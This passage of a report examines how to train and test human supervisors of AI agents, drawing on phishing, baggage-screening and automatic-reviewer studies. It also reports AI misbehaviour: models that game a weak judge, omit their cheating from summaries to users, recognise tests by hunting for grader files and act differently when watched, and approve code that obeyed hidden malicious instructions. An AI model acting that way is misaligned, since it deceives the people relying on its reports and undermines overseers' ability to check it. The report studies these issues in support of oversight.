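People who completed an interactive exercise were later 19% less likely to click than people who were offered one but didn't finish it. Those who finished may have been more conscientious to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the exercise did teach something, because people who finished a page of plain text showed no such advantage. The trial can't settle this because it didn't randomly assign who finished.

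All employees also had to take a yearly security course. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had last finished it more than a year earlier.

In other large trials, the benefit was also small at best. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that the training page didn't make them more resistant and may have made them more susceptible. Ho and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Caputo and colleagues that found no significant difference over three rounds of emails. A later study by Lain's group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a small improvement. But Ho and colleagues report that people who only received an email about the consequences of failing again did just as well, so the training may have worked mainly as a reminder.

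The kind of training could still matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment in which mindfulness training, which teaches people to pause and think about a request, worked better than either extra training in rules or no training. The experiment tested people with a single fake email ten days later.

None of these trials tested anything like a rehearsal with a debrief. In a rehearsal, a supervisor practises whether or not she makes a mistake, and spends ten minutes discussing the session with someone who knows the work. The page that phishing trainees closed within seconds is much closer to the simple warning that Hunter and colleagues suggest as a first correction. Live drills are therefore more promising for measuring supervisors than for teaching them.

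The history of phishing training is a reason for caution. Early laboratory studies were mostly positive, and in one of them volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. The benefit shrank or vanished when researchers tested the training on busy employees and compared them with a control group. Rehearsing the supervision of agents doesn't yet have even the early laboratory evidence that phishing training had.

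### Why people miss rare targets

Airports test their baggage screeners almost continuously. Software called threat image projection inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of some passengers' bags. When a screener spots one, the software identifies it as artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Airports use the results to find people who need more training. Under European rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate have to retrain and pass a test before screening again.

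The images also make threats seem less rare, which matters because people often miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that established this, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) explains the leading theory, which is that as targets become rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and may also stop searching sooner. Their ability to tell targets from other objects changes much less, so the catch rate and the false alarm rate both fall while d′ stays about the same. Earlier studies found the same pattern in radiologists and airport screeners as in novices, so experience doesn't seem to prevent it.

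Feedback can make this worse. People who are told after every image that they were right to find nothing learn how rare the targets are. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and abnormal blood cells in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received such feedback. Trainers who run live drills should therefore comment on the planted failures and not congratulate supervisors on each routine approval.

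Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. Students searched for a letter T among shapes like an L. One image in ten contained a T, and nobody told the students whether their answers were right. In one part of the experiment, the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, and circled the T after the student answered. The students then found more of the ordinary targets, with no measurable rise in false alarms. In a later version with two target letters, the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%.

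In another version, the students had to look for both T and O, but for some of them every planted target was the same letter. Those students got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in the later version suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the image. If all the planted actions are deletions, a supervisor may likewise look harder at deletions but not at payments.

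Other research is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies an earlier team tried for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images. The letters in Becker and colleagues' experiments were also unambiguous, which makes false alarms unlikely. An agent's actions are often debatable, so live drills could easily lead supervisors to refuse sound actions more often.

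Teaching people what normal looks like may help. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted object instead of particular threats, and could then search simulated bags effectively. Supervisors could similarly study many deletions that were sound and learn what evidence these leave in the log. This might prepare them for failures that no trainer has thought of, though nobody has tried it with supervisors of agents.

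In all this research, people searched a picture, usually for a few seconds. A supervisor also has to read and reason, so the effects will probably differ in size, but rarity is very likely still a problem.

### How a programme can deceive itself

Supervisors may learn to spot signs that an emergency is simulated instead of signs of the failure itself. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with fake threats projected into them. In 34% of the images, the threat looked artificial or the situation was implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of the images with threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with threats projected onto baggage. A screener who looks for odd edges and floating objects could score well on simulated threats and still miss a real bomb.

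Supervisors might recognize a planted approval prompt by its wording, by a slight delay or because it always arrives on the same day of the week. To check for this, the trainer can mix ten planted prompts with ten real ones and ask colleagues to guess which are which, without telling them what the drill is about. If they usually guess right from the appearance of the prompts, the drill needs more work. Supervisors also warn each other about drills. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long phishing study, varied the timing of its emails and never sent anyone the same template twice.

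Good results in drills can also hide failures elsewhere. In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons and fake explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to Fortune (2015). The figure comes from press reports, since Roth, the department's inspector general, told Congress that the official results were classified. The undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, so the figure isn't comparable with the 88% from the European airport. One tester had a fake explosive taped to his back, which no image of a bag would reveal. An agency that looked only at scores for projected images would have missed this problem. For the same reason, a live drill should sometimes test the whole chain, including whether the agent stops when the supervisor refuses.

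An organisation that trains everyone at once can learn little about whether the training worked. After those tests, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which employs the screeners, put nearly all of them through an eight-hour course. According to GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by the auditors of the US Congress, the TSA at the time surveyed participants in selected courses but didn't measure whether training improved security. Its target was for 90% of those surveyed to agree with positive statements about the training. Two years later, undercover tests still went badly, though an unnamed source told Good Morning America that the results had improved. Because there was no untrained group for comparison, nobody can say whether the course was the reason for any improvement.

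The tests need checking too. In 2016, GAO found that the TSA's data on screeners' performance were incomplete and unreliable. GAO later noted that the TSA had identified deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015.

A programme can also raise the catch rate by making supervisors refuse more of everything. Suppose training raises the catch rate from 14% to 30% and the false alarm rate from 3% to 10%. Then d′, which measures how well supervisors distinguish actions they should refuse from those they should approve, falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.76. The supervisors have only become more cautious. The extra caution may still be worthwhile where failures are catastrophic, but a written instruction to refuse more might have produced it at lower cost.

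The trainer should report results for practised and new failures separately, because an overall average doesn't show whether supervisors improved only on the failures they practised. For example, an overall detection rate of 45% could mean that supervisors caught 70% of the practised failures and 20% of the new ones.

### A trial that could settle it

A fair test compares supervisors whom the employer has assigned to different training at random. Three groups would answer the main questions.

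| Group | What the supervisors do for three months |
|---|---|
| Rehearsal with debrief | Six half-hour sessions, each with a ten-minute debrief |
| Rehearsal alone | The same sessions, with more practice in place of the debrief |
| Written warning | Read a page about how the agent can fail and what to check, then work as usual |

One group gets a written warning because a simple reminder worked as well as training in one of the phishing studies. Comparing the two rehearsal groups shows whether the debrief is worth ten minutes that supervisors could spend practising. If supervisors sit together and talk about the sessions, the employer should assign whole teams to groups instead of individuals, which requires more people.

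Every supervisor takes the baseline test before the training. They then do a live drill with a new kind of failure a month after the last session, and another five months after that. Half of each group gets failure A first and failure B second, and the other half gets the reverse, so that good scores on an easier failure aren't mistaken for lasting skill. The supervisors will know which training they had, but the person scoring the results shouldn't, because that knowledge could bias judgments such as whether a supervisor who stopped an action for a vague reason really caught the failure. The employer also writes down in advance which result counts as the main one, to avoid the temptation to choose whichever looks best.

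The number of people depends on the size of the improvement the trial should be able to detect. In Anthropic's experiment, about 14% of testers stopped the dangerous command. Suppose the aim is to detect a rise to 30%, with one planted failure per person. The usual standard is a two-sided test at 5%, meaning that a trial of useless training would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The usual power is 80%, meaning that four in five trials would detect a real rise of that size. The number of people in each group is then

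n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.22 × 0.78) + 0.84 × √(0.14 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.70)]² ÷ (0.30 − 0.14)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The two catch rates, 0.14 and 0.30, average 0.22, and the matching miss rates are 0.86, 0.70 and 0.78. The numerator is about 2.66 and the denominator is 0.0256, so each group needs about 104 people, or 312 for all three.

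| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A rise from 14% to 50% | About 25 |
| A rise from 14% to 30% | About 104 |
| A rise from 14% to 30%, with a stricter test because there are three comparisons | About 139 |
| A difference between 24% without a debrief and 30% with one | About 860 |

If rehearsal produces most of the improvement and the debrief adds only six points, as in the last row, very few employers could detect the debrief's effect with this method. Some people will also leave before the final test. If a fifth of them do, the trial has to start with 130 people per group to end with 104.

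Planting five failures per person would reduce the 104 supervisors needed to about 38, assuming a correlation of 0.2 between each person's results, which is a guess. The failures would have to be weeks apart, because each one makes the supervisor more alert to the next. An employer with 30 supervisors could train half of them three months before the rest and compare the two halves during those months. With five failures each, the smallest rise this could reliably detect would be from 14% to about 41%, so it would be better to pool results with other employers.

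Measuring the false alarm rate takes fewer people, because there are plenty of sound actions for each person to judge. If 104 supervisors each judge nine sound actions, the trial has 936 judgements. That is enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points either way, though the margin is slightly wider because one person's judgements resemble each other.

Individual results are much less certain than group results. Suppose a supervisor catches 10 of 20 planted failures. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 22 points either way, so her real catch rate could be from 28% to 72%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take 96 planted failures, which is more than five years of the rehearsal schedule, and her skill would have changed by then. Twenty failures are enough to show that someone who catches only two needs help, but not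 that a supervisor who catches 12 is better than one who catches nine.

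## Where human supervisors and AI systems differ in learning from practice

AI models also learn by practising in simulated settings, and developers have begun training them to admit their own mistakes. These methods resemble a supervisor's rehearsals and debriefs, and some lessons carry over between training people and training agents. But people and models learn from practice differently, and they give false accounts of what they did for different reasons.

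### A few dozen runs or several hundred thousand

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle then repeats. The grader can be a set of automatic checks, another model or a person. For an agent, one attempt (an "episode") may be a whole job in a simulated office, where it reads files, runs commands and submits a report.

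AI models need so many training episodes partly because a single score at the end of a long task gives little information about which steps led to it. A human supervisor can learn more from one run because she and the trainer use the debrief to look for the decision that most affected the outcome.

AI systems can train on far more examples than human supervisors can. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained on 600,000 worked solutions. A supervisor doing 28 runs a year would need more than 21,000 years to complete 600,000, though the comparison is inexact because the models imitated the solutions rather than attempting the tasks themselves.

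A developer can copy a trained model to any number of machines, and every copy starts with the same skills and the same faults. If the simulator rewarded the model for treating any recent backup as a good one, every copy will do so. Twenty supervisors who learned separately are more likely to have different weaknesses, although Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed that most people can share a weakness.

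| | Supervisor | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 28 runs a year on the schedule above | Often many thousands of attempts |
| During a long session | Her catch rate may fall as she tires | It doesn't get bored |
| Between sessions | She may forget much of it within weeks | It stays the same, but learns nothing new unless somebody retrains it or saves a note for it |
| When one has learned | Her colleagues still have to | Every copy of that version has the skill |

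With so much practice, a model can also learn to satisfy its judge without doing the task well. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The weak judge's scores rose during training, while a stronger judge found that the answers were getting worse. A supervisor can likewise score well by learning her trainer's habits, though with 28 runs a year she has far less opportunity to do so. The remedy for both is to keep some tests out of training.

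### What people may bring

People get little practice, but they are often assumed to make up for it by learning from a few examples. The spacecraft experiments partly support this. A single early failure made students less likely to follow a later false diagnosis, but practice with one kind of failure didn't protect them against another.

Models don't always need vast amounts of practice. Tsui removed about three quarters of one weakness in a small model by training it on 5,306 examples, and found that adding the word "Wait" after a mistake removed even more of it across a larger set of models, without any training. An employer whose agent ignores empty backups can add a line to the agent's standing instructions, and every copy will have it the same day, though the employer would still have to test whether the agent follows it. People seem to need fewer examples than a model in training,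 but it is an open question whether they also learn faster than a model given a well-written instruction.

Knowledge of the organisation is more likely to give human supervisors an advantage. A clerk at the bookshop may know that the database moved three weeks ago and that the person who set up the backups has left. An agent can't read this if nobody wrote it down. But only people who have such knowledge benefit from it. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues trusted their agents most readily when the work was unfamiliar to them, and the 34 people in Yan's experiment often disagreed about which actions a user would want. An agent can also search a whole company's written records in minutes. The employer should therefore choose supervisors who know the work and ask them in debriefs what they knew that the agent didn't, because some of that knowledge could be added to the agent's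 instructions.

Supervisors also differ from agents in responsibility, which isn't a skill. Unlike an agent, a supervisor can lose her job over a deleted database. This may make her more careful, but there is little evidence from agent supervision, because Anthropic's testers had no code of their own to lose. Keeping a person responsible may be right for legal and moral reasons, but it doesn't by itself raise anyone's catch rate.

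### How well models find their own mistakes

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) found that the models of the time couldn't improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. They did better when they could run their code and see the result, or check an answer with a calculator or search engine.

Tsui later investigated whether models lacked the knowledge to correct themselves or had it and didn't use it. He took a wrong statement, such as that one plus one is three, and presented it in two ways. Sometimes it appeared in the user's message, and sometimes as something the model had already written. He then measured the gap:

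blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 56% of the time when the user makes the error and 36% when the error appears as its own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.36 ÷ 0.56, or about 36%. The average blind spot across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%. These models could often correct a mistake and didn't only because it looked like their own.

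Tsui traces much of this blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Reasoning models, which learn from long solutions full of second thoughts, had little or no blind spot. Tsui also measured the 64.5% using errors he had inserted. When he showed models their own real mistakes as if someone else had made them, they caught only 4% to 11%. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, in which case no change of format would help.

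Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and computer actions for correctness or risk, either in a new conversation or immediately after producing them. The models tended to be more lenient when they had just produced the action, and giving them more room to reason didn't consistently help.

The size of the effect varied. In one coding test, the AUROC, which is the probability that a reviewer scores a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that had followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 right after leaking it.

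Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect by itself. The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just produced the action itself. A developer who tests a model's self-review on a fixed set of mistakes made by others will therefore overrate how well it reviews its own work. The models in this study were all from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

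Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to people's tendency to defend choices they have already made. The causes may differ, but the remedy is worth trying with supervisors. A month after a rehearsal, the trainer could mix one of a supervisor's own approvals with several by her colleagues, remove the names, and ask her to judge them all. Nobody seems to have tried this yet. She may also recognise her own decision, which is less likely with a model in a new conversation.

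### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists every explicit or implied instruction that the answer should have followed, judges whether the answer followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation can raise that score, and nothing in the confession affects the score for the main answer.

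In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of these counts were wrong. It wrote in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. Read literally, that is a share of all answers, including those with no violation. If the model broke instructions in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI attributes nearly all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model failed to detect its mistake. People who are sincerely wrong about their own performance have the same problem, which a promise of honesty won't solve for them or the model.

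Other researchers have trained agents to report themselves during a task. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) gave agents a reporting tool to use whenever they covertly did something wrong. For GPT-4.1, this reduced the rate of undetected successful attacks from 56% to 6%. GPT-4.1 was an old model by then, and the result doesn't show how well a much more capable agent would report itself.

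Without such training, an agent's account of its work can be badly incomplete. Forkast reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often left cheating out of the summary it gave the user, even though its private reasoning described the behaviour as cheating. Supervisors who rely on summaries need to practise spotting such omissions. A scenario could pair an accurate log with a pleasant final report that leaves out the one step the supervisor would have refused.

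The form of OpenAI's confession could also help supervisors. In the bookshop scenario, the rule called for a complete backup less than a month old. If the supervisor had to write down her evidence for each part of the rule, she could enter this morning's date beside "less than a month old" but would have nothing to put beside "complete". She might then check the folder again before approving the deletion.

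### Why a blame-free rule doesn't work on a model

A supervisor who fears punishment has a reason to hide a mistake, and a blame-free rule removes that reason because she no longer expects to be punished.

Training can distort a model's account of what it did even if the model doesn't fear or expect anything. If graders give lower scores to answers that admit a shortcut, such admissions will become rarer, and if they give higher scores to confident, tidy reports, those will become more common, whether or not they are true. Telling the model that nobody will punish it for honesty doesn't change this as long as the scoring stays the same.

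The developer also cannot simply stop scoring the account. A supervisor with nothing left to fear may tell the truth out of habit or because she wants to help. OpenAI's method rewards the model for honesty, so something has to judge how honest each confession is, usually without knowing what happened. OpenAI assumes that a true account is easier to produce than an invented one that would convince the judge. This held in the experiment with the weak judge, where confessions became more accurate even as the main answers got worse. The company calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computing power and data.

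Scoring a model's confessions separately from its work doesn't fully separate the two, because both kinds of training change the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training for honesty could in theory make such a model worse at its main task. Its method puts the honest behaviour in a small add-on that stays switched off while the model works.

Confessions may also have indirect consequences. If developers use them to find bad behaviour and then train the model not to repeat it, the violations most likely to remain are those the model doesn't confess, even though no confession was ever penalised. An employer faces a milder version of this problem when it promises not to punish admissions but moves everyone who admits a serious miss to duller work. Supervisors will notice and talk to one another, so the employer can at least expect complaints.

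Rewarding people for admitting faults would be a mistake, because they could easily invent small ones to collect the reward. OpenAI also has to watch for invented faults, and counts confessions to violations that never happened separately from accurate ones.

### Knowing that it is a test

People behave differently when they know someone is watching. Hospital staff, for example, tend to clean their hands more often when they can see an observer. An announced rehearsal therefore shows what a supervisor can do when she is trying, and only an unannounced live drill comes close to showing what she usually does.

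Models can also tell when they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that signs of such awareness rose from about 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The starting figure is less certain than the final one because *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, which summarizes a talk by Apollo's head, Hobbhahn (2025), attributes a starting value of 1–2% to a different model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The run was meant to improve general capability, and models sometimes searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how the researchers would score them.

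A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so counting only written mentions will miss some cases. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, therefore showed 12 models 746 records and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three companies' model families the newest did best. Because the researchers prompted the models to look for tests, these scores are closer to an upper limit than to what the models would notice unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models also differs between tests and real use.

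Li and colleagues note that a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. It may also guess wrongly what the test rewards. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises a safety test but concludes that it should obey every instruction, including the dangerous ones it is supposed to refuse.

One concern is that recent models may behave better when they recognise a test. According to Hobbhahn's summary, suppressing a model's awareness of being tested made covert misbehaviour more common. Anthropic found a moderate increase in misbehaviour when it did something similar to Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Suppressing part of a model's internal activity may have other effects too, so the increase isn't a reliable measure of how the model behaves in real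 use. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about Opus 4.6's alignment without substantial further experiments. It concluded that the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to awareness of the tests, as reported by Fortune (2025).

For a human supervisor, the difference between a rehearsal and a live drill is fairly clear because the trainer decides whether to announce it. A developer can leave a model's test unannounced and still not know whether the model has recognised it as a test. A model that does well in recognisable simulations may have learned to behave well only in those simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly concedes that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

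The closest counterpart to a live drill is a test built from real use. Li and colleagues describe taking a real conversation, removing the final answer and having the new model write its own. For an agent, researchers would also have to prevent its actions from causing harm without leaving a visible sign of this.

Li and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a model's test results also report how easily models recognise the test. Trainers of human supervisors could do the same if they have asked colleagues to tell planted prompts from real ones. For example, they could write, "supervisors caught 14 of 20, and colleagues identified 12 of the 20 planted prompts from their appearance". Readers would then know to be cautious about the 14, since the supervisors may also have recognised planted prompts by their appearance.

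### The Army's qualified agents

The US Army's cyber command describes its agents in terms it uses for people. In April 2026 it set up a small group called Task Force Lexington to build agents for what the Army calls work roles, such as data engineer and host analyst. The group created and trained agents in about 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said the agents train "to the same standard that humans get trained".

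AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a process for training AI agents. Each agent has a work role and a job qualification record, the Army's list of what a person in that role must be able to do. The agent trains, then goes on a mission while a human watches. When it makes a mistake, someone teaches it the right way and it retrains. Humans remain responsible for all risk.

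By October, the command was planning an entire cyber protection team of agents. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that agents check in with human teams daily and that the command plans to give them more independence gradually as they prove themselves. A governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, according to Ceder of Military Times. At the time, a human still checked all the agents' work.

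Much of this resembles how organisations bring on new staff. The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Cyber Education*, a proposal for training human analysts, likewise reserves unsupervised work for the senior level. It makes sense to start both people and agents with narrow duties, widen those duties as evidence supports it, and write down in advance what a role requires.

A pass is weaker evidence of competence for an agent than for a person, however. When a person qualifies as a host analyst, her colleagues can assume she has many abilities that nobody tested, such as recognizing that an empty backup is odd. An agent may complete every task on the list and still fail at a similar task that no human analyst would get wrong. Its list therefore needs to be longer and include more unusual cases.

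An AI agent can also take far more tests than a human supervisor. If it faced 2,000 planted failures instead of a supervisor's 20, the margin of error would narrow from about 22 percentage points to about two, provided the scenarios differed and the agent didn't recognise them as tests. The agent's result would be more precise than the supervisor's, but it might not be a better guide to real work.

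An agent's qualification can also expire sooner than a person's. A person changes slowly, so a yearly check may be enough, but an agent can change overnight if someone installs a new model, edits its instructions or gives it another tool. It should retake at least part of the test after any such change, and after retraining to correct a mistake, because a correction in one place can cause a fault in another. Eubank's public accounts don't specify whether "retraining" means changing the model itself or only its instructions, or what score an agent needs to pass.

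He has said that none of the agents has strayed so far, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, and he credits the tight limits on what they may do. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the agents are reliable, whether the limits are preventing errors, or whether human checkers have missed some.

The people who check the agents' work may have the hardest job. Ceder reports Eubank's claim that an agent can do in two days what takes a support officer six months. If checking the work takes a tenth as long as doing it, one person would still need about 12 working days for every two that the agent runs. The command has also planned training to teach its staff what AI can and can't do for them. The Army's standard for the agents would mean more if their supervisors also had to meet one that included a measure of how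 often they catch mistakes an agent makes at that speed.

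## When automatic review or a better display does more than training

Training won't help a supervisor who has to check more than anyone could read, or whose screen leaves out the evidence they need. In such cases the employer should change the job first. For some decisions, software can do the checking better, and the supervisor is more useful elsewhere.

### The argument that the job is at fault

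*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the usual design of AI agents undermines the supervision it relies on. Someone using an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving actions, following the agent's plan and foreseeing what could go wrong. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she stops examining each request. She also loses working knowledge, as Bainbridge's operators did, because she does less of the work herself.

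They suspect that tired supervisors can also make the agent worse. Developers often measure an agent by how rarely users object to it, and they train later models on people's feedback. If tired supervisors approve anything fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals will favour confident summaries over ones that invite questions, which makes the next supervisor's job harder. Rehearsals can't prevent this while the developer counts every click on "allow" as a success.

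The paper is a position paper, not an experiment. Its evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and from developers' own accounts. How much skill supervisors of agents lose, and how fast, is unknown. The feedback loop is a prediction, but the first step of the argument, that people stop examining prompts, fits what Anthropic's testers did.

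Mitchell and colleagues don't reject training. They list it as one of six kinds of remedy, which they want employers and developers to combine.

| Remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction | The supervisor records her own decision before she sees the agent's recommendation |
| Choice of decisions | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together |
| Monitoring | Software checks whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant |
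| Training | People regularly do the underlying work without AI |
| Workload | Supervisors take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles | The person who approves an action doesn't gain from it |

Mitchell and colleagues classify planted failures as a way to monitor supervisors. A supervisor who misses one may need retraining or just a break. The researchers also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

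Some decisions will stay with people even as agents improve, though probably far fewer than they face now. Mitchell and colleagues argue against the claim that better agents will soon make supervisors unnecessary. They say that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that current rules require human oversight, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting wishes will sometimes serve them badly. The last argument is the most durable, because however capable the agent is, somebody at the bookshop has to decide how much risk to its order records to accept for a smaller storage bill.

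### One set of commands, two reviewers

Anthropic's automatic reviewer is a classifier that examines each action before the agent takes it. It is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic ran it on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown its testers and reports how much the classifier's decisions overlapped with theirs; the remaining figures come from subtraction.

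| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Suppose that a refusal from either is enough to stop a command. The combined catch rate is then

reviewer's catch rate + share the reviewer allows × person's catch rate on that share

or 89.0% + 11.0% × 5.2%, which is about 89.6%. Adding an untrained person to the reviewer raises coverage by 0.6 percentage points.

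The testers refused 15% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, a gap that would rarely arise by chance. The commands the reviewer allowed probably also looked less dangerous to people. If the testers and the reviewer had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 allowed commands instead of six.

A course can raise a supervisor's catch rate without making anyone safer. For example, it might double the number of harmful commands she refuses, but only among those the automatic reviewer already blocks. A course that taught her to refuse half of the harmful commands the reviewer allows would improve safety, even if it changed nothing else.

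| | Her own catch rate | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| No course | 13.6% | 89.6% |
| Course A | 26.6% | 89.6% |
| Course B | 18.5% | 94.5% |

Course A looks better in an ordinary test, but only course B increases the number of dangerous commands that are stopped. An employer that uses an automatic reviewer should first run the planted failures through it, then build rehearsals mainly from those the reviewer allows.

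The form of practice also has to change. When automatic review is on, an action that the reviewer allows goes ahead without an approval prompt, so the supervisor can discover it only in the log or the finished work. She mostly sees prompts after the reviewer blocks an action, either because the agent asks for her permission or because three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, switch the software back to manual approval. These prompts are unusual and difficult. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), automatic review had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026, so many supervisors of coding agents will no longer face the steady stream of routine prompts that the experiment copied.

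### How far to trust the developer's figures

The comparison comes from Anthropic, which makes the reviewer. It used clearly dangerous commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many ordinary commands the reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Anthropic's other evidence also favors automatic review, but it too has weaknesses. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and a model graded the sessions.

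In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, automatic review reduced successful attacks on OpenAI's coding agent from 19.0% to 5.8%. None of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with hidden instructions succeeded under automatic review, but this shows little about the reviewer because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it.

Anthropic's reviewer did much worse in its first independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. An example would be a request to clear out old test servers without saying which ones. The reviewer missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8% of the sound ones, so its d′ was about zero, which is no better than guessing.

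Some of the misses happened because the reviewer didn't examine direct file edits, which made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. The agent often edited files directly when it couldn't find the command-line tool it expected, according to *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, besthub.dev's summary of the study.

Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4% in real use. The two sets of figures needn't conflict, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and tested an earlier version of the reviewer. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the systems it protects. The test suggests that a person could help by judging how far an unclear instruction extends. It doesn't show that people would do better, because nobody gave them the same requests.

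Automatic reviewers also differ in how they trade misses against false alarms. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, collected 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human annotators judged 1,000 of them to be outside what the user wanted. Ning and colleagues then compared their own checker, DeAction, with earlier ones. Their published figures imply these rates:

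| Checker and underlying model | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferAct, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 81% | 0.9 |
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Instant | 86% | 25% | 1.8 |
| DeAction, GPT-5.1 Thinking | 77% | 7% | 2.2 |

InferAct had the highest catch rate but also stopped four out of five sound actions, so catch rate alone is a poor guide for buyers. The models date from 2025, so current ones may do better on all three measures.

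False alarms are less of a burden when no person has to deal with them, because they take some time and computing power but none of a supervisor's attention. DeAction, for example, clears obviously sound actions with a quick check and analyses the rest at length. If it rejects an action, it gives the agent its reasons, and the agent proposes another.

### AI supervisors that intervene

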